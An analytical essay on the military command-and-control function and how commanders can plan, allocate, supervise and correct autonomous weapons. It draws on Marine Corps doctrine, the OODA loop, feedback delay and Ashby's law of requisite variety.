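# The military command and control function and the control of autonomous systems

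## What command and control is, and what its functions are

Command and control (C2) is the work by which a military commander decides what a force must do and sees that the force does it. It includes planning, allocating people and equipment, reading reports, giving orders and supervising how they are carried out. *Command and Control* (MCDP 6, 1996), a U.S. Marine Corps doctrinal manual, states that no single activity in war is more important. C2 does not destroy targets or deliver supplies by itself, but the Marine Corps argues that without it, units degenerate into mobs and random violence replaces force in the service of policy.

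Armies developed these practices around human subordinates. Some weapons can now select and attack targets without further input from an operator, and commanders have to fit them into the same practices.

### Commanders, authority and responsibility

A commander is the person a military organisation has lawfully put in charge of a body of troops. Everything else in C2 depends on that person's authority, which the U.S. Marine Corps traces to two sources. Official authority comes from rank and position and is backed by the organisation and the law. Personal authority comes from the other members of the organisation, who grant it to someone who is experienced, skilled and well regarded, and who sets an example. Official authority gives a commander the power to act, but it is rarely enough without some personal authority.

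Responsibility means accountability for results. Marine Corps doctrine requires authority and responsibility to match. Anyone who holds authority is accountable for the results of using it, and anyone accountable for a result must have the authority to start the actions that produce it. This requirement is easy to overlook when every subordinate is a person who can take orders, but it becomes a problem when a commander is accountable for a machine that can no longer receive them.

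The US armed forces share one official definition of command and control (C2). The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) gives it as the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces placed under that commander to accomplish a mission. Anyone can use this definition to check whether C2 exists in a given case, by looking for a designated commander with forces and a mission, but not to tell good command from bad.

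The words "command" and "control" mean different things to different armed forces. For the Air Force, command is the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation, and control is the authority to employ forces. This excludes the everyday sense in which the crew of an airborne radar aircraft "controls" other aircraft by directing them, which Air Force doctrine calls battle management. In Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), command consists of what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and what a commander does (make decisions and lead), while control is authority over only part of what a subordinate organisation does. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a US policy group, notes that a unit has only one command relationship but may have several control relationships at once.

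The notes to the Marine Corps's *MCDP 6* quote an older US joint definition of control as "physical or psychological pressures" meant to make an agent or group respond as directed. The Marine Corps itself prefers to use the word for the feedback a commander receives about the effects of action. A commander can therefore control a weapon in one sense but not the other, as when an officer has full legal authority over a drone but receives no information from it.

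### The standing of MCDP 6

The U.S. Marine Corps issued *MCDP 6*, signed by its Commandant, General C. C. Krulak, on 4 October 1996. A change published in April 2018 only made the wording gender-neutral. In September 2026 the Marine Corps' catalogue still listed the manual as "Current" and showed no successor. The manual opens with a short story about a fictional offensive, Operation VERBAL IMAGE, and then covers the nature of C2, the theory behind it and the Marine Corps' own approach.

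Leonhard (2024), writing for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, objects that current ideas of C2 rely on experience from the Second World War and the Cold War, and that most of this experience is fast becoming irrelevant. He makes the same objection to van Creveld's *Command in war* (1985), a history of command from ancient Greece to Vietnam. Leonhard grants that van Creveld foresaw growing complexity and change in how commanders work, but thinks too many of his examples come from European and Israeli wars of the industrial age.

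Krulak wrote in the foreword to the Marine Corps manual that the doctrine did not depend on any particular technology, since equipment is only a means to an end. A description of what a commander must do does go out of date more slowly than a description of equipment. But the manual assumes that subordinates are people, and that assumption is now dated. It lists people first among the elements of a C2 system, ahead of information and the supporting organisations, procedures and equipment. Under this doctrine, whoever receives an order should understand its purpose and, if necessary, improve on it, which can't be assumed of a machine without checking.

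### The functions and their different names

The U.S. Marine Corps prefers to speak of activities. It lists gathering and analysing information, making decisions, organising resources, planning, communicating instructions and other information, coordinating, monitoring results, and supervising execution. It leaves the list open to additions.

Alberts and Hayes, two American theorists of C2, drew up another list in 2006. Hepworth and colleagues take four functions from it:

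- establishing intent, meaning the goal or objective;
- determining roles, responsibilities and relationships;
- establishing rules and constraints;
- monitoring and assessing the situation and progress.

Alberts and Hayes added three functions. The first is inspiring and motivating people and winning their trust, which they included because commanders also lead. The second is training and education, and the third is provisioning, which covers both allocating existing resources and seeking new ones. The U.S. Air Force lists four major activities: planning, preparing, executing and assessing.

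Van Creveld studied command as a historian, through the problems that army commanders have had to solve, including staff organisation and administration, communications, weaponry and logistics. The chapter titles of *Command in war* run from "The Stone Age of Command" through "Railroads, Rifles, and Wires" to "The Helicopter and the Computer". His approach includes supply and the passing of messages in command, whereas a list of mental activities such as deciding and assessing can make them seem separate from it.

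Five functions cover most of the items in the three doctrinal and theoretical lists: planning, resource allocation, assessment, supervision and correction. The table sorts the items by function. The fit is loose, and several items could go in more than one row.

| Function | MCDP 6 | Alberts and Hayes | U.S. Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Making decisions; planning; communicating instructions | Establishing intent; establishing rules and constraints | Planning |
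| Resources | Organising resources | Determining roles, responsibilities and relationships; provisioning | Preparing |
| Assessment | Gathering and analysing information | Monitoring and assessing the situation | Assessing |
| Supervision | Coordinating; monitoring results; supervising execution | Monitoring and assessing progress | Executing |
| Correction | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |

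None of the lists includes correction under its own name. The Marine Corps treats it as a natural consequence of monitoring, since the commander learns the results and adjusts. Correcting people needs little special provision. A battalion commander who sees a company going the wrong way can radio it, and the officer who answers will usually grasp the problem even if the message is clumsy. A commander who sees a machine making a mistake can correct it only if a link to the machine still works and its designers built it to accept a corrective command.

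The table has no row for two items from Alberts and Hayes. The first, inspiring subordinates, is a part of leadership that does not apply to a machine such as a torpedo, although the people who use the machine must still judge how far to trust it. The second, training and education, has a rough counterpart in development and testing. Engineers outside a commander's authority do much of that work before the commander receives the system.

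### A process, judged by its results

The U.S. Marine Corps warns, alongside its own list, that C2 is a process, meaning a collection of related activities, rather than a procedure, which is a specific sequence of steps for a specific task. C2 may contain procedures, but a commander who treats all of it as one has misunderstood it. In the VERBAL IMAGE story, a division commander, Major General Bishop, reworks his plan with his staff after an enemy column appears in an unexpected place. He lets them argue, cuts the discussion off, sometimes takes their advice and sometimes seems to have decided already. An officer who watches him reflects that this works, though Bishop never does it quite the same way twice.

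The purpose of command and control is effective military action, so how smoothly the process runs is not a measure of success either. In another scene in the story, Second Lieutenant Rachel Connors, whose platoon has orders to attack a hill, reports that the hill is deserted and that her Marines could walk up. Her superiors refuse to change the timetable. The preparatory fires begin at 1530 as scheduled and last five minutes, the platoon sweeps up the slope, and Connors reports no casualties and no ammunition spent, while a real battle goes on elsewhere without her. Almost every activity on the Marine Corps list takes place, including planning the attack, allocating fires, passing orders and following progress. But nobody acts on the one report that should have changed the plan, although it arrives in time.

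Results alone are an awkward measure of command, though. Commanders help to define the mission, so a timid one can succeed at something trivial, and a good one can lose to a stronger enemy or to the weather. A fair judgement has to consider both the results and how well the commander performed the functions. This matters for autonomous systems because they encourage reliance on procedure. A completed launch checklist shows only that the operators worked through it. A mission that ends without an accident shows little more if nothing happened to test the commander's control of the system.

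### Before, during and after the action

Much of C2 happens before the fighting starts. The U.S. Marine Corps counts planning, training and education as part of it, along with the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and how it should end. During the action, C2 consists of giving guidance as the situation changes, and afterwards it includes analyzing what happened and what to do differently next time.

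The Marine Corps uses the immediate-action drill as an example of control established in advance. Troops practise a response, such as how to react to an ambush, until they can carry it out by reflex. They can then do what their commander wants without stopping to consider an order, because they learned the commander's direction in training.

For a guided missile in flight, C2 has to be so quick and so precise that only computers can perform it. An aircraft on its final approach to a runway is an intermediate case, in which people follow a set of rules. Devising tactics and strategy is at the opposite extreme, and MCDP 6 reserves it for skilled and experienced people because it demands judgement.

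American doctrine thus accepted thirty years ago that a computer may carry out part of C2. That part is limited, because a person ordinarily chooses the missile's target before launch and the computer only steers. The Marine Corps also classes a weapon's fire control, like air traffic control, as a technical form of C2, and its manual sets these technical forms aside to deal with the overall conduct of military actions. A weapon that selects targets falls into both categories, because the choice of what to attack, which used to belong to the conduct of the action, now takes place inside the fire control.

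### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, last updated in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the current wording, under which such a weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, but that need no further input to attack.

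The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to Cherry and Johnson's *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, such a weapon may still automatically find and track possible targets, rank them, point them out to an operator, time the shot and home in on the target. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on who selects the target and has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is.

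Other governments define autonomy differently, and international negotiators have not agreed on a definition. Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College, quote a 2018 British definition under which an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". They also quote a Chinese paper from the same year that lists five characteristics, including that no human intervenes during the whole task and that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The choice of definition can settle whether commanders can control autonomous weapons before anyone examines a weapon. Under the Chinese definition, no commander could control an autonomous weapon during its task, because a weapon that someone can stop does not count as autonomous. The American definition is more useful because it leaves that question open.

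A second vocabulary describes where the operator stands in the "loop" that runs from sensing through deciding to acting. Cherry and Johnson give a civilian example of each position:

- With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task and then waits for a person to act before it continues. Their example is a collision warning system in a car.
- With a human *on the loop*, the machine senses, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can step in to stop it, as in supervised robotic surgery.
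- With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts without reporting back to its user. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner.

These labels describe how a machine is used at least as much as what kind of machine it is. Cherry and Johnson note that even the vacuum cleaner may drop back to semi-autonomous operation when it gets stuck and needs help. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously but enter service as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A change of orders could take the operator of such a weapon out of the loop without any change to the hardware.

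Each of these weapons acts for a period without human intervention. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, writes this period as the interval from *t*<sub>m</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>. Unless a communication channel stays open during the interval, a commander must make every decision before it begins. Even an open channel may not help much. A defensive weapon can finish firing at an incoming missile before a person has understood what is happening, and an underwater vehicle crossing deep ocean at a few knots gives its operator so little to watch that attention drifts. Analysis afterwards can improve the next mission and may show who was at fault, but it comes too late to protect the people the weapon has hit.

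### The question for the functions

Cherry and Johnson believe that existing law, together with responsible state policy and practice, already provides enough C2 for lawful use. They compare an autonomous system with a Marine platoon. The platoon has latitude in how it carries out its mission, within limits set by its orders, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the standing instructions on when troops may use force). A self-driving car likewise has latitude within geographic restrictions and safety mechanisms. The comparison is fair for limits set in advance but weaker for the other functions. Lieutenant Connors noticed and reported that her hill was empty, although nobody had told her to look for that, whereas a machine reports what its designers equipped it to detect and report.

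The directive leaves the duty with people, requiring commanders and operators who authorise, direct or carry out the use of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could put service members at risk, and asked what would protect commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

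The Pentagon is meanwhile acquiring more such systems. On 30 September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. Two weeks later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all are weapons. But the Marine Corps and Alberts and Hayes both include monitoring in their lists of command and control functions, and correction depends on it.

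If a commander of human troops performs one of the functions badly, subordinates can notice the error and make up for it. Control of an autonomous weapon depends more on how well the commander performs the functions. Can a commander control such a system by planning, allocating, assessing, supervising and correcting?

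## Control as feedback to the commander

The U.S. Marine Corps treats control as feedback, so even if an autonomous weapon obeys every order, the officer commanding it must also find out what it is doing in time to change the next order.

### Two views of control

In the traditional view, command and control both run from the top of an organisation to the bottom. A commander gives orders and then makes subordinates follow them. The commander is "in control" and the subordinates are "under control".

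The U.S. Marine Corps keeps only the first half of this. Command still flows outward from the commander, who decides what needs doing and directs or influences others to do it. The force acts, and the situation changes, partly because of the action and partly because of the enemy, the weather and chance. Control is the information about the new situation that returns to the commander, who compares it with the goal and adjusts the next order to account for the difference. Because this feedback shapes the commander's next decision and, through it, what the force does, the commander is part of the system that feedback controls.

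Feedback includes reports from subordinates, intelligence about the enemy, word from neighbouring units and new guidance from above. In the VERBAL IMAGE story, the most important report of the battle passes laterally, between two captains. Captain Knutsen, a helicopter pilot, spots an enemy armoured column in an area that planners had judged impassable. He would normally report it to the air support centre, but bad weather has disrupted radio contact all day and his airfield is nearly half an hour away, so he lands in a clearing and tells the nearest company commander, Captain Takashima. Takashima sees that his own mission no longer makes sense and tries to reach his battalion commander about turning the force toward the column.

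Another scene illustrates the traditional view. Lieutenant Colonel Hewson, a battalion commander, follows his platoons as green symbols on a computer map. When one passes the mouth of a draw, a small valley that looks on the map like a good covered approach, he orders it to turn and go up. On the ground, Lieutenant Connors faces a wall of thorny undergrowth, and one of her squads has already found a better route less than 200 yards ahead. Hewson marvels at how much more control he has than in his days as a squad leader. He is right in the traditional sense, because his orders reach further down than they used to, but he has rather little control in the Marine Corps sense, because the screen shows him the platoon's position but not the undergrowth.

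### Regulation and feedback in Army doctrine

The US Army has only partly followed the Marines. Its manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines control as the "regulation of forces and warfighting functions" to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. (Warfighting functions are broad groups of military tasks, such as intelligence, fires and supply.) This is close to the traditional view, but the manual also denies that command and control is a one-way process, and it lists feedback as one of four elements of control, alongside direction, information and communication. In the Army's account, control helps a commander answer the same two questions that feedback answers for the Marines: how the actual situation compares with the desired one, and whether the plan needs adjusting to bring them together.

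The U.S. Army also wants feedback to flow from higher headquarters to lower, and warns that commanders whose subordinates are afraid to share bad news will work from faulty assumptions. It quotes the British general J.F.C. Fuller, who thought that an army without such communication would fight two battles, "a mythical headquarters battle and an actual front-line one".

A case from May 1940 helps to explain why the U.S. Army keeps regulation in its definition of control. The German army had to move large forces through the Ardennes on a few roads, using march tables that set out the movement of each column. Some commanders disliked their assigned routes and did not keep their units to them. On the second morning, General von Kleist blamed the resulting problems mainly on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if things got worse. A few days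 later, at the Meuse, the army expected the same junior leaders to use their initiative constantly. Feedback is a poor substitute for making everyone keep to the march table on a crowded forest road, because a report of a traffic jam arrives after the jam has formed.

The two definitions are therefore less opposed than they look. An officer in charge of people normally has both kinds of control, because the same radio carries orders down and reports up, but an officer in charge of a machine may have only one.

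### The OODA loop

The U.S. Marine Corps models the whole cycle with the OODA loop, which comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. Captain Takashima goes round it once in the clearing:

- He *observes* when he takes in Knutsen's report and looks at the map.
- He *orients* when he works out what the report means, which is that the enemy is six or seven kilometres away and his original mission is out of date.
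- He *decides* that the battalion should turn and fight at a town called Culverin Crossroads.
- He *acts* by calling his battalion commander.

The Marine Corps includes supervision and monitoring in the fourth step, acting on the decision, along with communicating it. The commander tells people about the decision, sees that they carry it out and follows the results, which become the observations for the next round. If a weapon attacks without reporting back, its commander can communicate the decision but can do very little to supervise the attack or monitor its results. The next round then has to start from whatever other sensors happen to detect.

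Every commander in a force runs a separate loop, at a different speed. The manual stresses completing the loop faster than the enemy. Each action changes the situation, so the slower side keeps responding to circumstances that have already passed and falls further behind with every cycle. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research institute, traces the influence of Boyd's ideas on network-centric warfare. Network-centric warfare was a set of US and NATO concepts, from the mid-1990s onward, for using shared information and precision weapons to speed up decisions.

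### Criticisms of the loop

An organisation does not wait to finish one pass through the loop before starting the next. Jim Storr, a British officer, calculated that a division that followed the loop strictly would need at least 36 hours to respond to anything, because planning takes at least 12 hours and carrying out an operation takes about 24. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster.

The U.S. Marine Corps concedes much of this in the notes to its manual, where it calls the loop a simplification and admits that any division of command into steps is partly artificial. Boyd's defenders reply that the critics are attacking the wrong diagram. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd drew a fuller version with arrows marked "implicit guidance and control", which show that a force can go straight from orientation to action without a separate decision. According to *Boyd’s Really Real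 OODA Loop* (2012), Boyd thought it best to use this shortcut as much as possible against a thinking opponent. This reply answers the criticism of Boyd's theory, but not of the four-step circle that the Marine Corps manual teaches. The shortcut also depends on orientation, which Boyd saw as the product of culture, heritage and previous experience, and a machine has only what its designers and training data have put in their place.

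Other critics doubt that a model that originated in the cockpit suits a large organisation. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay from a NATO-accredited air power centre, points out that a large force contains many people running loops at different paces. These loops depend on one another and add points where things can go wrong. The Marine Corps manual already allows for many loops, but it does not explain how the fast and slow ones fit together. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* acknowledges that some scholars have found the leap from the cockpit difficult. It also discusses a critic who calls Boyd a "blind strategist" and blames maneuver warfare, the style of fighting Boyd inspired, for catastrophic decisions in Iraq and Afghanistan. The article calls this criticism facile, though it accepts that Boyd was not a professional historian.

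The most practical objection is to the emphasis on speed. JAPCC argues that a quicker decision is not necessarily a better one, and that a side may gain more by waiting for the right moment than by rushing through its own loop. Haste can also worsen the effects of a bad observation. According to a 2010 article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, Boyd's main ideas included not only recognizing changing conditions quickly but also continually adapting the methods by which people gain understanding. The Marine Corps allows for patience when the situation calls for it, but its manual also describes speed as an essential element of command and control, and someone who skims it could easily conclude that the faster side always wins.

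Some researchers would revise or replace the OODA loop. Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, offered Canada's defence research agency a new model of command decisions built on the four activities in the title. *OODA Loop 2.0* (Kennedy, 2021), a master's thesis by a Marine major, keeps the loop but argues that Boyd paid too little attention to observation. Boyd's pilot looked out of the cockpit, whereas a modern commander mostly sees what sensors have detected and networks have formatted, transmitted and displayed, and each of these stages can introduce errors. James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, draws on the loop to criticise the use of artificial intelligence in command decisions, and concludes that the spread of the technology makes human involvement more important.

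The loop is still useful for finding where in the cycle a function belongs, but much less so for predicting whether the cycle will bring a force closer to its goal.

### Goal, error, correction and delay

That prediction needs control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system near a desired state. The notes to the U.S. Marine Corps manual trace its idea of control to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, and to a 1987 lecture by Boyd. Kennedy describes a similar model by Joel Lawson, in which a command and control system senses its surroundings, compares them with a desired state and acts to bring the two closer. Five terms are enough to describe how such a system behaves:

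- The *goal* is the state that the commander wants.
- The *measured state* is the actual state as the latest report gives it.
- The *error* is the difference between the two.
- The *correction* is an order meant to reduce the error.
- The *delay* is the time that passes before the commander can respond to a change.

Suppose a crewless patrol boat has been running 8 kilometres east of the straight line it should be following. Every hour its commander receives a report and orders the boat to move sideways by some fraction *k* of the reported error. The boat obeys exactly and completes the move within the hour.

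If the reports are up to date, the best choice is *k* = 1. The commander orders a move of 8 kilometres to the west, and after an hour the error is gone.

Now suppose that each report is an hour old. If *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the error at hour *t*, then

*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *e*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k* *e*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

With *k* = 1, the first order again brings the boat onto the line. But the next report describes the boat as it was an hour earlier, 8 kilometres to the east, so the commander orders a second move of 8 kilometres and the boat ends up 8 kilometres west of the line. The report after that describes the boat when it was on the line, so the commander does nothing and the boat stays 8 kilometres to the west. The table shows the error over several hours, with negative numbers for positions west of the line.

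| | Hour 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1, current reports | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 1, hour-old reports | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| *k* = 0.5, hour-old reports | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.25, hour-old reports | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With hour-old reports and *k* = 1, the boat never settles. With *k* = 0.25, the error shrinks toward zero (8, 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5) without the boat crossing the line. The commander, boat and goal are the same in both cases. Every report is accurate for the hour it describes, and strong correction does harm only because the reports are stale.

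If the error changes by the same factor *r* every hour, the equation becomes *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0. For values of *k* up to 0.25, the solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks steadily. Above 0.25, they are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the boat swings from side to side. The swings shrink if *k* is below 1, stay the same size if it equals 1, and grow if it is above 1.

The same arithmetic shows that correcting more often can increase the error if the information is no fresher. Suppose the commander starts correcting every half hour, still with *k* = 1 and with reports that are an hour old. Each correction now responds to the position two steps back, and the error runs 8, 0, −8, −16, −16, −8, 8, 24. After three and a half hours the boat is three times as far from the line as when it started. This supports the critics who worry about haste, although a commander who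 shortened every delay in the loop by the same amount would still benefit.

The hour in the example combines several delays that Kennedy separates. Sensor delay is the time between an event and its detection, and processing delay is the time before the information appears in usable form. After the decision, it takes time to start the action and more time for the action to take effect. The delay that matters for a ship under missile attack is the total time from the enemy's launch to the interception, so a faster display does not help if the interceptor still leaves too late.

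The U.S. Marine Corps warns that each person or headquarters in the chain of command that passes on information also delays and distorts it. For example, each time Lieutenant Connors radios for instructions that afternoon, her superiors tell her to wait, and the orders arrive too late. The Marine Corps suggests that commanders watch critical events for themselves, rely on shared understanding so that they need fewer messages, and let the person on the spot decide. The third remedy shortens the loop most, because the person who sees the error also corrects it. An autonomous weapon also corrects its own course or aim, but toward the goal in its software, which may not exactly match the commander's.

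Unlike the commander in the example, a real commander can remember the orders already sent, and could therefore realise at hour 1 that the second report was out of date. A human skipper would also help by asking why the boat should move 8 kilometres west when it was already on the line. A crewless boat would follow the order unless its designers had included a check for orders of this kind.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

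Even timely reports are of little use to a commander who has no suitable response to them. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, formalized this idea as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states something can take.

The law deals with a regulator, which is any person or device that acts to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances, the regulator has *R* possible responses, and the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. Then the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety". With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, for example, at least 4 outcomes remain possible, and the regulator would need 12 responses to hold the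 result to a single outcome.

The law means that a commander's orders can't correct more kinds of problem than there are different orders to give. If an operator can only make a weapon speed up or slow down, even a skilled operator can't redirect it when it is heading for the wrong valley. The commander can gain more responses or keep some of the disturbances away, for instance by using the weapon only in open sea, where it won't encounter civilian buildings.

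Ashby's law doesn't require a commander to have a personal answer to every event, because subordinates are also part of the regulator. A division copes with more situations than its general could list, since hundreds of officers and sergeants respond to what is in front of them. The law also doesn't rule out every simple control. An abort command that makes a missile fall harmlessly into the sea sacrifices the mission, but it gives the same outcome for many different disturbances, so Ashby's condition does not hold and one response may be enough.

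To keep control, a regulator needs enough responses and must also pick the right one in time. Ashby added that no regulator can do better than its information allows. An operator with a hundred possible commands, but a display that shows only whether the weapon is switched on, would have to guess which one to use.

A weapon that can deal with more situations by itself gives its commander more control only if it pursues the commander's goal. Designers might leave out this condition when they use the law to argue for more versatile weapons. If the weapon has mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle, its ability to follow the bus around corners and through smoke makes the commander's problem harder.

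### What it means to be in control

The U.S. Marine Corps goes on to argue that precise control in war is a delusion. People tend to imagine a commander as a chess player whose pieces move promptly and exactly as directed. The Marines accept that a gunner may control a weapon and a pilot may control an aircraft. But they doubt that a flight leader directly controls how the other pilots fly, or that a senior commander controls the squads doing the fighting. A commander may influence what the enemy does, but can't control the enemy, the ground or the weather.

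There are several reasons for this conclusion. Commanders are often far from the fighting, and their troops are scattered. The troops are people who are trying to survive and are likely to make mistakes. The enemy has a will of its own. War is also what scientists call a complex system, in which every part responds to its own circumstances and thereby changes the circumstances of all the others. In such a system a tiny cause can have an enormous effect, and it is often impossible to tell which cause produced which effect. An operator can be in control of a machine, even one with a great many parts, because somebody designed the ways those parts interact.

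Commanders should therefore settle for a looser kind of influence, which the Marine Corps compares to the willing cooperation of a basketball team. In the story, General Bishop likewise tells his staff not to try to control every moving piece, only to keep the chaos flowing in the same general direction.

The argument is convincing about battles, and the boat example partly supports it, since a commander who reacts strongly to every old report can create the disorder he is trying to remove. But "delusion" is a strong word, because commanders do control some things precisely, such as when the artillery opens fire, and the German march tables show that an army sometimes depends on such precision. The Marine Corps itself accepts detailed command, meaning explicit central instructions that leave little discretion, for procedural or technical tasks.

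### Gunner's weapon or commander's subordinate

An autonomous weapon falls partly on each side of this contrast. It is a machine, which suggests that somebody can be in control of it, but it also responds to its own circumstances at a distance from its commander, as a squad does.

There are strong reasons to treat an autonomous weapon as a machine. It has no fear and no wish to survive. The Marine Corps remarks that nobody could get people to act like mindless robots. That is a reason to expect only loose control over human subordinates, but it does not apply when the subordinate is a robot. Engineers can also test a weapon many times under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a platoon.

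A gunner's control depends on choosing the target, seeing where the shot lands and adjusting the next one with very little delay. An autonomous weapon chooses the target itself, and may do so where nobody can see the result. Its internal parts interact as designed, but nobody designed its interactions with decoys, weather, passing vehicles and other weapons. According to the Marine Corps, even simple parts can produce unpredictable and uncontrollable behaviour when they react to one another. Twenty autonomous boats that each follow a few clear rules may therefore behave as a group in ways that no test of a single boat would reveal.

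The alternative is to treat the weapon as a subordinate and accept that its commander can only loosely influence it. This better describes the distance and the unpredictability. But loose influence works with Marines because of how they use their freedom. Captain Takashima abandons his orders because he understands their purpose, and he tries to tell his battalion what he intends. A machine may or may not be able to understand a purpose in this way, and a commander who simply assumes that it can gives up precise control for nothing in return.

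This second answer is also the more dangerous one. If precise control in war is a delusion, a commander whose weapon attacks the wrong vehicle can blame the nature of war. The Marine Corps argument does not support that excuse. Its claim that nobody controls a battle as a gunner controls a weapon assumes that somebody does control the weapon. It is sensible to hold commanders to the gunner's standard for what the weapon does, including where it goes and what it attacks, and to the looser standard for how the battle turns out.

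Meeting the gunner's standard requires a working feedback loop. A remotely supervised drone may have one if its reports are recent, its operator has a useful range of commands and the commands arrive in time. A torpedo with no communication link has no such loop while it runs. However well it keeps to its settings, its commander has no control over it in the Marine Corps sense. The commander can control it only in the older sense, by deciding before launch where it may go, how long it may run and what it may attack.

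## Planning, limits set in advance and the allocation of resources

If a weapon will be out of contact, planning must also provide much of the control that operators would otherwise exercise by supervising and correcting it.

### What planning does

The U.S. Marine Corps defines planning as developing practical schemes for future action. Before a commander decides, the staff studies the mission, the enemy and the ground, and checks whether each possible course of action is feasible. After the decision, the staff turns the commander's choice into a plan the force can carry out by allocating resources, setting times and arranging coordination between units.

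Planning also happens at three levels. Conceptual planning sets the aim and general idea of an operation. Functional planning produces the supporting schemes, for example for logistics or intelligence. Detailed planning covers schedules and calculations, such as how many trucks a resupply run needs. In a landing from the sea, conceptual planning would settle where to land and why, and detailed planning would produce a table of which boat lands when.

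Planning further ahead gives a force more time to prepare, but the future is less certain, so the plans have to be less specific. The Marine Corps therefore uses long-range planning to identify options, and it values the planning more than the resulting document. A plan gives people a common starting point from which to adapt. It is good if it helps them act effectively when something unforeseen happens, even if little goes as designed. In the VERBAL IMAGE story, the division has to redo its intelligence, fire support and logistics plans in the middle of the battle, and an officer reflects on how much preparation flexibility takes.

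This theory is hard to apply to a machine. Staff officers who have argued over six options know why they rejected five of them, and they can revive one if the chosen plan fails. A weapon receives only the final settings. Its instructions must also be precise, even when they cover events far in the future. An underwater vehicle that will be out of contact for a month needs exact rules for conditions that its commander can foresee only vaguely, and the Marine Corps thinks precision is least reliable in such conditions.

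### Allocating resources

The Marine Corps says that without uncertainty, command and control would be a simple matter of managing resources. It also wants commanders to have authority over, or access to, everything their missions require.

The air tasking order, which sets out the missions for aircrews in a theatre, shows how much work planning takes. *Fighting Today's Peer/Near-Peer Fight with Today's Technology*, written by Phillips, Taylor and Vincent when they were US Air Force majors at a staff college, describes how American staffs produce it. The air commander issues guidance, which planners, analysts and lawyers turn into a ranked list of targets. Planners then match weapons and aircraft to the targets, and the finished order adds routes, controlling agencies and tanker plans, with alternatives in case a tanker drops out. The ranking matters because there are rarely enough aircraft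 and tankers for every target.

People also reallocate resources among themselves. During the battle in VERBAL IMAGE, another company commander takes over one of Captain Takashima's platoons without asking. Takashima is about to object, but he realises that the platoon is part of the other captain's fight and that he is too busy to direct it, so he accepts the change. Two crewless boats could make such a transfer only if their designers had provided for it.

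With an autonomous weapon, the allocation of resources can itself be a form of control:

- *Fuel* limits how far and how long a weapon can travel. In still air, a drone that flies at 50 kilometres per hour and carries two hours of fuel can't get more than 100 kilometres from its launch point, even if its software fails.
- *Munitions* limit the number of attacks. A drone with one warhead can make only one.
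- *Communications* determine which weapons can report back. If a radio network can carry video from only four of twenty drones, the commander has to choose which four to watch.
- *Attention* works in a similar way. The Marine Corps advises commanders to spend their time on critical tasks and delegate the rest, which for an operator might mean watching the drones nearest to civilians.

Commanders also keep a reserve, which is part of the force held back for unforeseen events. After General Bishop commits all his forward units to a pursuit, his staff notes that the division will have to form a new reserve somehow. A weapon that has been launched and can't receive orders is no longer part of the reserve, no matter how much fuel it has, because nobody can give it a new task. The reserve consists of the weapons still on the ground or still responding to orders, along with enough spare operators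 and radio capacity to use them.

### Limits on an autonomous weapon

A control measure is a limit set in advance on where, when, how or against what a force may act. Cherry and Johnson expect commanders to restrict autonomous weapons by time, area, energy supply and type of target. Rules of engagement can set outer limits on the same things, but Cherry and Johnson stress that these rules are not tactical control measures and do not replace a commander's judgement. The commander will usually need tighter limits for a particular mission.

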